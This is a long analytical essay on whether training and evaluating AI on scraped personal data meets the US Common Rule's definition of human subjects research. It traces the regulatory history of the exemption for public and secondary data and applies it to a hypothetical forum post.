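# Whether Training and Evaluating AI on Scraped Personal Data Should Count as Human Subjects Research

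## What is human subjects research, and how does AI use scraped personal data?

Human subjects research is research in which an investigator gathers or uses information about living people. In the United States, a federal policy called the Common Rule governs much of it. Institutional review boards (IRBs), which are committees usually based at universities and hospitals, examine studies before they start. AI developers also gather information about living people, in far larger amounts. They train models on text and images copied from the web and test them on similar material, mostly without involving an IRB or asking the people who wrote the text or appear in the images. Whether this work counts as human subjects research depends on a few legal definitions and on what one thinks they are for.

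### Why committees review research on people

The US system for overseeing human subjects research dates from the 1970s and responds to a series of abuses, of which the Tuskegee study is the best known. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service watched syphilis progress in hundreds of poor Black men in rural Alabama. Researchers denied the men treatment to study the natural course of the disease, according to the *AMA Journal of Ethics*, quoted in Gill (2026), *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*. Two years after the press exposed the study, the National Research Act of July 12, 1974 created a national commission to work out the ethics of research on people. The commission's Belmont Report of April 1979, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) keeps online under the title *Read the Belmont Report*, rests on three principles. Respect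 for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who are less able to. In most cases, the commission wrote, this requires that people enter research voluntarily and with adequate information. Beneficence means doing no harm and getting as much benefit for as little harm as possible. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gets the benefits. The commission also said that any activity with an element of research should go before a review committee.

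### The Common Rule as a series of questions

HHS and fifteen other federal departments and agencies adopted the Common Rule in 1991. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), the text stayed virtually unchanged until a major revision in 2017, which institutions have had to follow since January 2019. Readers can work through five questions to see how the current rule treats a project.

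1. Does the rule bind the institution? Under HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), the policy applies to research that a participating federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. The word "institution" takes in private bodies as well as public ones, so a company that accepts a federal grant for a study on people must follow the rule in that study. A company that pays for its own research usually need not, though separate regulations from the Food and Drug Administration may apply if it is testing a medical product.

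2. Is the activity research? The Code of Federal Regulations' *Definitions for purposes of this policy* (2020) describes research as "a systematic investigation" that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", meaning findings that should hold beyond the cases studied. What the institution calls the activity makes no difference: a service program can contain research. Four kinds of work fall outside the definition by decree, namely journalism and scholarship about particular individuals, public health surveillance, criminal investigation, and national security operations.

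3. Is there a human subject? This has to be "a living individual", so the dead have no protection here. An investigator can make someone a subject through contact, by intervening in the person's life or interacting with them and then using what comes of it. Contact is not necessary, however. It is enough that the investigator "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates identifiable private information" about the person.

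4. Is the work exempt? The rule has eight exempt categories, which range from ordinary classroom studies to taste tests of food.

5. If the work is not exempt, which level of review applies? Either the full board takes it up or a smaller group of reviewers handles it by an expedited procedure.

The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the HHS office that oversees the system, orders these questions a little differently. Its *Human Subject Regulations Decision Charts* place federal support after the questions about research and human subjects. A "no" to any of the first three questions excludes a project from the rule, so the order affects only how an excluded project is described. On OHRP's chart, a privately funded study of patients' medical records is still research involving human subjects, but the HHS regulations do not cover it, though the institution may choose to follow them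 anyway.

The answer to the third question depends largely on the words "identifiable" and "private". Private information includes behavior in a setting where a person "can reasonably expect that no observation or recording is taking place". It also includes information that someone gave for a specific purpose and "can reasonably expect will not be made public". The regulators' example is a medical record. Such information is identifiable if the person's identity "is or may readily be ascertained by the investigator". This standard depends on what the investigator can readily do, but a determined stranger with better tools might identify people whom the investigator could not. The regulators evidently saw this difficulty, because the 2017 revision requires federal agencies to reexamine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years, with help from experts in re-identification.

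The important exemption for scraped data covers secondary research, which reuses information first collected for another purpose. HHS lists four conditions, and research needs to meet only one. The first is that the identifiable private information is publicly available. The second is that the investigator records the information so that nobody can readily tell whom it concerns, and neither contacts the people nor tries to re-identify them. The other two cover certain uses of health information under the medical privacy law HIPAA, and certain research for federal agencies with data that the government already holds.

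### Exempt work and work with no human subjects

"Exempt" and "not human subjects research" are different determinations, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Either can allow a researcher to proceed without full board review, but they depend on different questions and leave the researcher with different duties.

Suppose a researcher at a federally funded clinic copies ages and test results from patients' files but leaves out the names. The patients are human subjects because the researcher used identifiable private information, but the study is exempt because the notes identify nobody. The study loses this exemption if the researcher later calls a patient. If a colleague in another city receives only the table of ages and results and cannot trace anyone, the colleague's work involves no human subjects. The Common Rule therefore does not apply to that work, and the exemption's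 conditions do not bind the colleague.

Exempt projects may also face some scrutiny. OHRP cautions that a project mixing exempt and nonexempt activities is not exempt, and a few exemption categories require limited IRB review. Local policy can add further requirements. Fresno State's *Federal Regulations & Policy for Research Subjects* requires researchers to log all research, including exempt studies, in a campus system. The chair of a department's review committee may be the only person who has to review an exempt study, but a university-wide committee must review it if it has outside funding. Other campuses have different policies, but Fresno State's means that someone there knows an exempt study exists, which the Common Rule does not guarantee for work that involves no human subjects.

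### What reviewers do

An IRB conducts a full review at a meeting, where a study needs the votes of a majority of the members present. The board has at least five members, including a scientist, a nonscientist and someone with no tie to the institution. It checks that the researchers have minimized risks to subjects, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the value of the knowledge, that subjects are selected fairly, and that arrangements for consent and privacy are adequate. It is not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge, such as effects on public policy.

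Expedited review is for minor changes to approved studies and for listed types of research that pose no more than minimal risk, meaning the risk people ordinarily face in daily life or routine examinations. The board's chair or one or more experienced members can approve a study or require changes, but only the full board can reject it. Limited review is narrower. It applies to certain exempt categories and mainly concerns whether the researchers adequately protect privacy and confidentiality or, for stored data, whether people gave broad consent to later research.

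IRB review does not guarantee that subjects are asked for consent. The Congressional Research Service explains that an IRB may waive consent if the research poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver will not adversely affect people's rights and welfare, and the research would not be practicable without the waiver. A study of two million records could easily be approved this way. Bringing AI training under the Common Rule would therefore not by itself mean asking everyone whose words are in the data, though arguments for or against review sometimes wrongly assume that it would.

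### The path of a forum post

Scraping is the automated copying of material from websites, and it is nearly as old as the web. In *Web Scraping for Research*, Brown, Gruen and colleagues (2024) trace it to the World Wide Web Wanderer, a 1993 MIT program that followed links from page to page to measure how fast the web was growing. They write that technology companies large and small now scrape continually, for profit and without explicit permission.

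In a hypothetical case, a woman with Crohn's disease, a chronic gut illness, joins a patients' forum that anyone can read without an account. Posting as "riverside_jo", she describes a bad month, names her town and the hospital that treated her, and mentions that she has not told her employer. She is writing for the few dozen regulars who usually reply.

The first outsider to copy Jo's page is whoever runs a crawler, a program that follows links and stores the pages it finds. This might be a search company, an AI developer, or a nonprofit such as Common Crawl, which gives its copies of the web away. The crawler fetches Jo's page among millions of others, without anyone reading it. The forum's owner has some control over this and can post a file called robots.txt that sets out what crawlers may fetch. According to Brown and colleagues, most large companies do not index sites that opt out this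 way. Owners can also forbid scraping in their terms of use, as most social media companies do, but a California court held in 2024 that Meta's terms did not stop a company from scraping pages that were visible without logging in. Jo's only options are not to post, or to take the post down and hope that no crawler has already copied it.

Next, a team at a company or a university runs software over the crawl to remove spam, duplicate pages and text in unwanted languages, and sometimes to mask email addresses and phone numbers. Such filters tend to keep clear English in full sentences, which is how Jo writes. Her post contains no email address, so a simple mask leaves it unchanged, including its mentions of the town and hospital. The engineers who write the rules look only at samples of the output, so they are very unlikely to see her post.

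If the team releases the dataset, it puts the files on a hosting site, typically with a paper describing how it made them. Other people then download copies for purposes the team never had in mind. Even if Jo then deletes her post and the forum removes it promptly, it remains in the downloaded copies. Many developers keep their datasets private, in which case Jo has no way of finding out whether her post is in one.

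In pretraining, a developer trains a model to predict what comes next in each passage of the text, and each passage slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. The result is a foundation model, a large model that the developer or others can adapt to many uses. Jo's post is a tiny part of the training data. The engineers at this stage care about the dataset as a whole and have no interest in Jo, which is relevant to the legal question of whom an investigator is studying.

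Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular use, and the people who do it may never have met the people who did the pretraining. At this stage, developers can take a specific interest in Jo. A start-up building a chatbot for people with chronic illness might seek out patients' forums and pay contractors to label each post by how distressed the writer seems. A contractor would then read Jo's account of her illness and judge her state of mind.

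Evaluation means testing what the model can do. Many tests, such as math exams, use no personal data. But a research group might collect several thousand forum posts and measure how well the model guesses each writer's diagnosis or home town. Jo's post would then be a test item, and the answer key would include that information about Jo.

Nobody along this route asks her permission. The forum's owner is the only party likely to have her email address, and the owner is not doing the research. Everyone afterwards has a block of text, perhaps with a username and a link, among a vast number of others. The work also passes between institutions with different obligations under the Common Rule. A university lab with a federal grant could do the filtering, a company could train the model with its own money, and a second university could run the evaluation. Each would answer the five questions only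 for its own part, and their answers could differ.

### Three questions to keep apart

The dispute over this work contains three questions, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes answering different ones.

One question is whether current law covers the work. Someone can answer it by applying the Common Rule's definitions to what a given developer or researcher does, without judging whether those definitions are good.

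Another question is whether the law should cover it. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service suggested that policymakers consider whether the Common Rule should apply to secondary research that uses identifiable private information to develop AI, and whether the rule's protections are sufficient. HHS appears to favor loosening the rule. Its statement of regulatory priorities lists a revision meant to reduce burdens on researchers and review boards, with changes that include "expanding exemptions." Gill, who opposes the plan, reported on September 20, 2026 that HHS was still working on the proposed rule.

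The last question is whether the work needs any oversight, from an IRB or anyone else. Someone could think that IRBs would be very bad at reviewing a web crawl and still want an outside body to inspect datasets before their release, or want the law to give Jo a right to have her post removed. A developer who replies that its data are public and therefore exempt has at most answered the question about current law. A critic who shows that scraping hurt somebody has given a reason for oversight, but would need a further argument that an IRB should provide it.

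## How did public and secondary data come to be exempt from review?

US regulators exempted public and secondary data in January 1981, about ten years before the web existed. The exemption came at the end of a long argument over whether committees designed for medical experiments should also oversee scholars who interview people. *How Talking Became Human Subjects Research* (Schrag, 2009) traces that argument in detail, using the health department's internal memos from the National Archives. Zachary Schrag, a historian at George Mason University and a critic of IRBs, thinks health officials took charge of the social sciences with little evidence that anyone needed protection from such research. The documents he cites are useful even to readers who disagree with him. But he writes very little about records, so the main sources for the data exemption are the rules and the reasons regulators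 published with them.

### The hurried rules of 1974

Federal review began with medicine. In February 1966 the surgeon general, William Stewart, announced that scientists with Public Health Service grants would need colleagues at their own institutions to review their plans in advance. Dael Wolfle, who sat on the advisory council that had recommended this, told the health secretary in 1980 that the council had never meant to include "research based upon survey, questionnaire, or record materials", because such research could not do the kind of harm that medical studies sometimes did. But James Shannon, who directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), thought a scientist with a needle caused less trouble than one who probed an insecure person's sex life. By December 1966 the Public Health Service was requiring review of behavioral and social research as well.

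After the press exposed the Tuskegee study in July 1972, officials at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which became HHS in 1980, feared that Congress would give control of research ethics to a new agency outside the department, so they hurried to publish formal regulations. Charles McCarthy, who had recently joined NIH and later headed the office that ran the system, recalled that pressure from Senator Edward Kennedy led the department to skip or shorten its usual internal checks. He conceded that the result was "a set of flawed regulations." Another official, Richard Tropp, remembered an understanding that the department would keep negotiating until it had a rule suited to every type of research, but it never produced one. The department published the regulations on May 30, 1974, a few weeks before Congress passed the National Research Act.

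These first rules protected "subjects at risk", meaning people whom research might expose to physical, psychological or social injury. A study of old files would presumably have needed review only if someone could say how it might injure the people in them.

### The 1978 definition

The National Commission that Congress had created finished its work in September 1978. Its recommendations removed the test of risk, so its definition of a human subject applied whether or not the research was likely to hurt anyone. That definition was close to today's and included people about whom an investigator only obtained "identifiable private information." The clause that matters most for scraped data comes from this definition.

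The commission does not seem to have studied that kind of research closely. According to Schrag, its staff sociologist warned the members that federal agencies did many things one could easily call human subjects research "that we have not even thought about." The commission did pay for a survey of how IRBs were working. A breach of confidentiality that had harmed or embarrassed a subject was reported in three of the 2,039 projects surveyed, and harmful effects were reported in four of the 729 behavioral projects.

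Schrag takes these figures as a sign that there was little to regulate. McCarthy argued in a memo of December 1980 that documented abuses were rare because review was working. The survey cannot settle this, since it looked at institutions that had IRBs. A comparison that officials made in 1979 offers somewhat better evidence. They found that most of the department's own surveys had gone ahead without IRB review and that nobody could point to any bad consequences. For records, though, a lack of reported harm is weak evidence either way, because a patient who never learns that a researcher has read her file is unlikely to complain.

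The commission wanted to keep low-risk research under review but make the review lighter. A single IRB member could approve some studies, and an IRB could waive consent. The idea of exempting whole categories of research from review came from the department.

### Two lists and a formula

In the spring of 1979, officials argued about how to turn the commission's report into regulations. Peter Hamilton, the department's deputy general counsel, thought that most surveys were innocuous and that making IRBs review them all would distract the boards from dangerous studies. The health agencies disagreed. Gerald Klerman, who ran the agency for mental health and drug abuse, warned that an unauthorized disclosure about someone's mental illness or childhood behavior could stigmatize that person for life. NIH added that leaks could damage people's job prospects, family relationships and credit. Schrag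 complains, fairly, that neither cited an actual case. But the harms they described come from disclosure, so a leaked record can cause them as easily as a leaked interview.

The department could not agree on what to exempt, so on August 14, 1979 it published two lists of possible exemptions and asked the public to choose. Alternative A, which came from the lawyers, exempted surveys and observation if nobody could identify the subjects, and projects that avoided sensitive topics. Alternative B reflected the health agencies' view and exempted particular kinds of work, such as market research, journalism and history.

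The best-known critic of the approach was Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT. He became involved in 1975, when MIT's review board told a colleague not to interview Boston activists who were breaking the law in their campaign against school busing, because prosecutors might use the interviews against them. Pool thought such prior review was an attack on free speech and on the idea of a university.

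Edward Pattullo, who chaired Harvard's IRB, was a more moderate ally. He accepted that social research sometimes humiliated people and that a breach of confidentiality might do worse, but he thought a free society had to tolerate such harms, as it tolerates those of investigative journalism. He proposed that research on legally competent people should need no prior review if it involved "neither deceit, nor intrusion upon the subject's person", nor the withholding of resources that the subjects were used to or needed. By November 1979, twelve scholarly and education associations wanted this rule in the regulations.

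Pattullo was thinking mostly about conversations, in which an adult can refuse to answer. His formula would exempt nearly everything if it were applied to records. Someone could copy a competent adult's psychiatric file, name included, without deceiving or touching anyone or withholding anything. But the person in the file has no chance to refuse, so the argument from free conversation does not extend to records as easily as the formula does.

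### The January 1981 rule

Ronald Reagan's victory in November 1980 nearly stopped the new regulations, because nobody expected his administration to welcome any. McCarthy therefore presented them as a cut in regulation that would free about 80 percent of research from oversight. Schrag found no sign of a study behind that number and thinks McCarthy almost certainly made it up. McCarthy said in 2004 that the rules were no less strict than the old ones, but "looked like they were because we wrote some exceptions." That claim is hard to reconcile with the text of the rules, and even Schrag concedes that they would probably have forced only a handful of social science projects a year into review. Secretary Patricia Harris signed the rules in the last week of the Carter presidency, and they appeared on January 26, 1981.

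HHS received more than 500 comments (HHS, 1981). Commenters who chose between the two lists preferred Alternative A by five to one, and the department based its exemptions on that list. It saw "considerable merit" in Pattullo's approach of defining what the rules covered instead of listing what they did not, but rejected his formula because it might exempt risky kinds of research that nobody had thought of. Any mistakes in a list of exemptions would instead subject low-risk research to review, and the department gave itself the power to waive the rules in those cases.

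Apart from its exemptions, the 1981 rule also limited review by funding source. The 1979 draft would have required review of all nonexempt research on people at any institution that took HHS money for such research, even if someone else funded the particular study. Most commenters on this proposal objected, and the department's general counsel found no clear basis for it in the National Research Act. The final rule covered only research that HHS conducted or funded. Institutions still had to supply a statement of principles for all their research, and the department urged them to review the rest voluntarily. Even the draft would not have covered a company that took no HHS research money, so the narrower final rule did not create private developers' freedom from review.

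The department also restored the word "private" to its definition of a human subject. The commission had written "identifiable private information," but the department's 1979 draft counted anyone about whom a researcher obtained "identifiable information." Some commenters objected that the draft definition took in history, biography and journalism. The department wrote that it expected restoring the word to free from review nearly all library-based historical, literary and political research, along with the observation of people in streets and crowds.

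Public material thus fell outside the rule on two grounds. Some of it was not private, so nobody in it was a human subject. The rest could qualify for the exemption for existing data, which covered "the collection or study of existing data, documents, records" and medical specimens if the sources were publicly available, or if the investigator recorded the information so that nobody could identify the subjects, directly or through a code or other link.

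The exemption for existing data attracted little attention. Nearly 300 commenters wrote about exemptions in general and nearly forty about the ones for surveys and observation, but fewer than twenty addressed this one, and most of those supported it. Its critics worried about confidentiality, and a few suggested expedited review instead. Other commenters asked HHS to make clear that the exemption covered only information already collected for some other purpose. HHS agreed and added wording to show that public sources counted too. It responded to the confidentiality concern by saying that "other federal, state, and local laws or regulations are sufficient" to protect people when research uses only existing information. Investigators and their institutions would be responsible for obeying those laws.

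The department was much more careful about surveys. A survey lost its exemption if three things were all true: the researcher recorded who the respondents were, disclosure could expose them to legal liability or damage their finances or employability, and the questions concerned sensitive conduct such as drug use or sexual behavior. The exemption for existing data had no such test of harm, so a grantee could copy names and details of drug use out of public court files without approval, but would usually have needed approval to collect and record the same information by survey. When some commenters asked for a looser rule on educational tests, the department refused because "the risk is increased when identifiers are introduced," but it did not apply that reasoning to public records.

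### What the reasoning assumed about records

The department named no particular privacy law, though its argument depends on every record being covered by one. That was plausible if it was thinking of institutions' files, as its examples suggest. The only example of private information in its definition was a medical record, and the exemption listed documents, records and pathological specimens, all of which hospitals keep. A hospital or government agency usually had duties of confidentiality, and someone on its staff had to decide whether to give the researcher access. Even so, "sufficient" overstated the protection. The Privacy Act of 1974 governed files held by federal agencies, but Congress did not pass HIPAA until 1996, so in 1981 the confidentiality of an ordinary patient's chart depended largely on state law and on the hospital.

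Public sources are harder to fit into the argument, because a privacy law generally does not stop people from reading what is already open to them. In 1981, much of the protection for people in public files came from inconvenience. A researcher had to find out which courthouse or library held a document, go there, and copy it. Building a profile of one person from scattered public records was possible but slow, and almost no one could do it for a million people. The department did not mention any of this, and probably had no reason to, but its confidence makes most sense on the assumption that research on public records would stay about as laborious as it was.

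The condition about recording also fits a researcher who takes notes by hand. Someone who reads a medical chart can protect the patient by writing down the age and diagnosis but not the name. A program that downloads a web page, however, records everything on it.

The 1981 decision was still reasonable for its time. Access to most sensitive records did go through an institution, and hardly anyone objected. But the wording did not limit the exemption to the circumstances that made it reasonable. No records clerk controls access to a forum post like Jo's, from the previous section, and the exemption does not depend on whether any privacy law applies to the post.

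### The Common Rule of 1991 and the advice of 1995

In 1983 a committee of federal employees chaired by McCarthy began turning the HHS regulations into a government-wide policy. The first public version, the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Proposed Model Federal Policy for Protection of Human Subjects* (1986), dropped the survey exemption's reference to sensitive conduct. A survey on any topic would now need review if it recorded respondents' identities and disclosure could damage them. The final version added damage to reputation to the list of harms. Schrag calls this backsliding and counts 28 words deleted and two added. Pool had died in 1984, and no comparable critic took his place.

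The committee left the exemption for existing data unchanged. *Redline of Unofficial Final Revised Common Rule* (2017), which prints the old regulations against their replacement, shows the exemption in the same words HHS used in 1981. The Common Rule of June 1991 therefore made it harder to question people without review, but not to study existing records about them. This was probably an accident, though the motive is difficult to establish because the committee held no hearings and its records do not survive.

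The regulations did not settle who should decide whether a project was exempt. In 1979 the department's lawyers had intended researchers to decide for themselves, because checking each claim might amount to the review that the exemption was supposed to spare them. The department also asked for comments on making researchers file a written justification. Commenters were evenly divided, and HHS dropped the idea in 1981, though it would still look at claimed exemptions when considering applications for its own funds. As late as 1988 an assistant secretary wrote that an institution could let the investigator, an official or the IRB's chair decide.

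In 1995 the Office for Protection from Research Risks, the predecessor of OHRP, changed the advice on exemptions without amending the regulations. It wrote to IRBs around the country that investigators "should not have the authority to make an independent determination" that their research was exempt and should check with the IRB or another designated authority. Schrag objects that the office gave no evidence that researchers were misusing the exemptions, and he holds the letter largely responsible for a revival of IRB activity in fields where researchers had thought they were free of it. For data research, the letter did not make any public dataset subject to full review, but it meant that at many universities someone other than the researcher would hear about the project.

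### The revision of 2011 to 2017

HHS and the White House science office opened the next round in July 2011 with a request for comments. One suggestion was to delete the word "existing" from the data exemption, so that researchers could use information that someone else would collect in the future. In September 2015, HHS and fifteen other departments and agencies went much further with a full proposal to move public data, and data recorded without identifiers, out of the exempt category and into a new one called "excluded." Researchers would have decided for themselves that the rule did not apply to excluded work, with no administrative check.

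The departments defended this by arguing that reviewing low-risk studies took more of researchers' time and institutions' money than the small added protection was worth. They admitted that the plan assumed investigators would judge their own work accurately, and that they had no procedure for when collaborators disagreed. They still expected people doing excluded research to respect the Belmont principles, although the rule would not have required it.

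About fifty commenters discussed this part of the proposal, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). Many said that investigators should not make the decision themselves, and many wanted an exemption instead of an exclusion. The departments dropped exclusions altogether and put the data provisions into the exemption now at 46.104(d)(4). They did not write the 1995 advice into the rule. According to HHS's excerpts from the notice, the final text gives institutions flexibility over who decides and does not require them to document the decision.

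| | 1981 wording, kept in 1991 | 2015 proposal | 2017 final rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the research | Exempt | Excluded | Exempt |
| When the data must exist | Already existing | Now or later | Now or later |
| Extra conditions for public sources | None | None | None |
| Extra conditions for data recorded without identifiers | None | No contact, no re-identification, no analysis that could create identifiable private information | No contact, no re-identification |
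| Who decides | Not specified | The investigator | Not specified |

The 2015 text in the table would have barred analyses that "could lead to creating individually identifiable private information", a phrase broad enough to cover researchers who never looked anyone up but whose methods revealed subjects' identities. The final rule forbids only re-identifying the subjects, and the departments did not explain the change where they discussed the condition. Neither version applied such a limit to public sources, and the final rule did not adopt a commenter's request to forbid re-identification in public datasets too. Another commenter asked what "recorded by the investigator" means for electronic data. The departments reported the question but did not answer it in their explanation of the final condition.

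Regulators dropped the word "existing" for a practical reason. Under the old wording, an investigator studying specimens from a hospital's pathology laboratory could use only those already there when the study began, which made little sense if the laboratory was going to collect more in its ordinary work. Most commenters who addressed the change supported it. Answers to a researcher's own questionnaire still do not count as secondary data, but the exemption is no longer limited to records that exist when the study begins. Suppose that a federally funded laboratory copies Jo's forum every month, and that her posts count as publicly available. The old exemption would have covered only posts she wrote before the project started, while the new one can also cover those she writes later.

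The departments described public availability broadly. Their description covers archives in a public library, government records that anyone can request, and information from a company that members of the public can get by asking, registering or paying a fee. By that description, a file of personal details that a company sells to anyone is publicly available.

Their reason for exempting such material had also changed. The department had relied on privacy laws in 1981, but in 2017 the departments wrote that for secondary research with public information, "IRB review would not reduce the risk," and offered little further support. Presumably they meant that anyone can already see the information, so restraining one researcher would not protect the people in it. HHS gives a similar reason for exempting observation of public behavior, namely that other people could watch it anyway.

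That argument is convincing for a historian who quotes an old newspaper, but as a general claim it is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same Federal Register notice, where the departments described how research had changed since 1991. They wrote that the amount of data, the ease of sharing it and "the ways in which it can be used to identify individuals" had been unimaginable when they first adopted the Common Rule, and that disclosing information could cause significant harm. If combining public records can reveal something that no single record did, a reviewer can reduce the risk by persuading a researcher to drop a column, blur a location or keep the combined file private. The data ethics scholars Jacob Metcalf and Kate Crawford had criticized the 2015 proposal for assuming that public data are low in risk. Apart from requiring the departments to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable"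 every four years, the final rule did little to address that criticism. The departments also abandoned a proposed set of standard privacy safeguards for identifiable information.

The regulators were more cautious about the exemption's provisions for HIPAA-regulated health information and for government records, although both provisions let researchers keep names. They argued, much as HHS had in 1981, that other privacy laws were adequate and that a second set of rules would be a burden. But this time they named the laws, and those provisions apply only where the laws do. A researcher using public data, however, can claim the exemption even if no privacy law protects the people concerned.

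The explanation about risk is not binding. HHS says in a disclaimer that its excerpts from the notice reflect how it understood the rule at the time, are not enforceable, and may not match its later interpretation. HHS could therefore interpret "publicly available" more narrowly without rewriting the exemption.

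## Does training a model on scraped data meet the US definition today?

Training a model on scraped data usually falls outside the Common Rule or is exempt under it. The companies that build the largest models mostly pay for the work themselves, which puts them outside the rule, and a university lab covered by the rule can normally treat scraped pages as public. People who study the rule disagree, though, about whether training a model is research and whether a scraped photo or post is "about" the person it came from. These disagreements matter most when the work is neither privately funded nor based on public data, for example when a federally funded lab trains on posts from a closed forum.

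The fullest official discussion is probably *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022), by the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP). SACHRP advised the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) but could not make rules, so its opinion is not binding. HHS terminated the committee effective March 31, 2025, according to the HHS web page *SACHRP Committee*.

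### Who has to follow the rule

The Common Rule applies only to research with federal involvement, so a company that uses its investors' money to train a model on a web crawl has no duties under it, however personal the data are. The same would be true if the company used that money to interview people about their illnesses. A university lab that does identical training with a federal grant has to consider the remaining questions.

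Under the text that HHS publishes, the head of a federal department makes the final judgment about whether the policy covers a particular activity, and can extend its requirements to other research that the government supports or regulates. Neither power would let a department apply the policy to a company whose research has no federal connection.

Some institutions apply the rule voluntarily. GBMC, a hospital group near Baltimore, applies it to all research at its sites, regardless of funding source, and an AI company could adopt the same policy.

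Maryland makes the federal regulations mandatory for all research using human subjects, including research those regulations would not otherwise cover (FindLaw, *Maryland Code, Health-General § 13-2002*, 2025). The Maryland Attorney General (2002) told the governor that the bill would fill a regulatory gap, and quoted a national bioethics commission's remark that an "unknown amount" of research without federal money was "completely unregulated under the federal system." The law took effect on October 1, 2002, and allows the Maryland Attorney General to ask a court to stop unlawful research.

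A developer that trains models in Maryland therefore cannot rely on its private funding, but it can still use the exemptions. The attorney general reasoned that a researcher whose project fits an exempt category is complying with the federal regulations, so the state law does not remove those exemptions. Someone must still decide whether a project fits, and the attorney general read the regulations as implying a reasonable process for this. The letter also repeats the 1995 federal advice that investigators should not make the decision by themselves. A Maryland company with no such process might be breaking the law even if all its data are public. The letter is much older than foundation models, and it does not resolve the case in which engineers in Maryland start a training run on computers in another state.

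### Whether training is research

Under the Common Rule, research must be systematic and designed to produce or contribute to generalizable knowledge, and it includes "research development, testing, and evaluation". Pretraining is certainly systematic, but people dispute whether it is designed to produce or contribute to such knowledge.

SACHRP first separates collecting data from using them. A social media company that stores posts or a hospital that keeps charts for its ordinary business is not doing research. The question of whether the work is research arises when someone uses the material to build a model.

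On one view, building a model is product development. The company wants a chatbot that people will pay for, and anything its engineers learn is a means to that end. SACHRP describes a similar argument about data that developers collect only to train or validate an algorithm. It accepts the argument if they intend to use the algorithm only on the original dataset. If they intend to use it for a wider population, or on data that nobody has collected yet, SACHRP compares the algorithm to a diagnostic test. A company developing a blood test has to try it on some patients to find out how it will perform on others, which is why those patients are research participants. SACHRP thinks AI tools should have the same degree of oversight. The comparison does not appear in an earlier version of the committee's answers, from July 2022, which HHS also keeps online.

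Almost every model meets SACHRP's condition, since a model that worked only on its training data would have little use. That makes the argument powerful but perhaps too broad. Spam filters and fraud detectors also generalize from some people's data to other people's, and few IRB members would want to review them. The comparison is most convincing for a narrow model whose developers learn something about people. For example, developers who find that a program detects nine in ten cancers on scans have learned something about patients. Pretraining a general language model doesn't produce such a definite finding about the people who wrote the text.

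A commercial activity can still count as research, because one activity can have two purposes. A company that trains a series of models and publishes how their performance changes with the amount of data is contributing to generalizable knowledge by most standards, even if it also sells the best model. Some IRBs consider publication. Loyola University's board, as quoted in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2023), asks researchers whether they will present or publish their data. But the federal definition does not mention publication, and a finding can be generalizable even if the company keeps it secret.

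A funded lab that trains a model for a paper is surely doing research. Whether company pretraining counts as research is less clear, but the answer seldom has legal consequences outside a state like Maryland.

### Whether scraped data are about anyone

A human subject is a living individual "about whom" an investigator obtains information. For Kaushik and colleagues, who counts as a subject depends on those two words. Their paper is about crowdworkers, people whom researchers hire through online platforms to label data, write examples or answer questions. In practice, few researchers seem to ask how the law treats these workers. Of 703 papers that used crowdworkers at leading language-technology conferences from 2015 to 2020, only 14 mentioned IRB review or an exemption, according to a count the paper cites.

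Kaushik and colleagues distinguish information about a worker from information that only comes from one. In one experiment, researchers asked each worker to write seven truths and seven plausible lies, collected the workers' ages and genders, and studied how deception varied with age and gender. Those workers were human subjects. In another project, workers marked the parts of speech in a text so that researchers could train a model to do the same. The researchers interacted with these workers and used what they produced, but the workers were not human subjects because the information was about grammar, not about them.

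They give two main reasons for treating the second group as part of the research team. First, researchers sometimes do this labeling themselves, and nobody thinks they are experimenting on themselves, so the same task should have the same status when a hired worker does it. Second, if merely supplying useful information made someone a subject, every member of every research team would be one, including the assistant who enters the results. IRBs disagree about when supplying information makes someone a subject. Whittier College's board states that interviews about things or policies, such as cafeteria menus, may not involve human subjects, while Loyola's test has no such exception.

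SACHRP considered whether scraped images are "about" the people in them when a researcher copies the images from websites to characterize human faces in general and has no interest in any particular person. The committee compared this to laboratory medicine, where researchers who collect blood results to establish a normal range are not interested in any particular donor either. It reasoned that AI has therefore not created a new problem. SACHRP concluded that the regulators never intended a separate inquiry into whether identifiable private information is about someone, and that requiring one would make decisions about exemptions needlessly burdensome. In its July version, the committee said more bluntly that if a project uses identifiable private information, those individuals "should be considered human subjects."

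The two positions disagree less about faces than they appear to. Kaushik and colleagues point out that research can involve information about individuals without being research about those individuals. Their example is a study that measures particular patients' blood pressure to learn about everyone with a disease. A face is likewise a fact about one person that a researcher uses to learn about people generally, so their distinction gives no obvious reason to exclude it.

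Text is harder. Jo, the forum user from the first section, might write one post about her symptoms and another about how to repair a bicycle. Both posts come from her, but only the first is about her. A developer could argue that even the first post has no special role in pretraining, because it is used as a sample of English, much as a crowdworker's grammar labels might be. Kaushik and colleagues lend this argument some support, since they consider what the analysis is about as well as what the data are about.

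The wording of the rule counts against that argument. When an investigator gets information through contact with someone, that person becomes a subject only if the investigator also uses, studies or analyzes it. For identifiable private information, obtaining it is enough. So if Jo's post about her symptoms is private and identifiable, a funded lab that obtains it for research meets this part of the definition, whatever the lab does with it next. Any large crawl will contain many passages like hers, along with passages about people who never posted anything, such as someone's account of a sister's miscarriage.

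Kaushik and colleagues interpret the wording better, because SACHRP never explains what purpose "about whom" would serve if nobody had to consider it. SACHRP's approach is much easier to apply, since no lab can sort a billion pages by whether each one is about its author. For any sizable crawl, both approaches probably lead to the same answer. Some of the people in it are potential human subjects, and the case depends on whether their information is private and identifiable.

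### Private information that is publicly available

The Common Rule's first exemption for secondary research covers "identifiable private information" that is "publicly available." These terms seem to contradict each other, since people can reasonably expect that private information will not become public. If anyone can read Jo's forum without an account, she would have trouble showing that she could reasonably expect her posts to stay private. In that case her posts are not private information, so she is not a human subject and the lab does not need an exemption.

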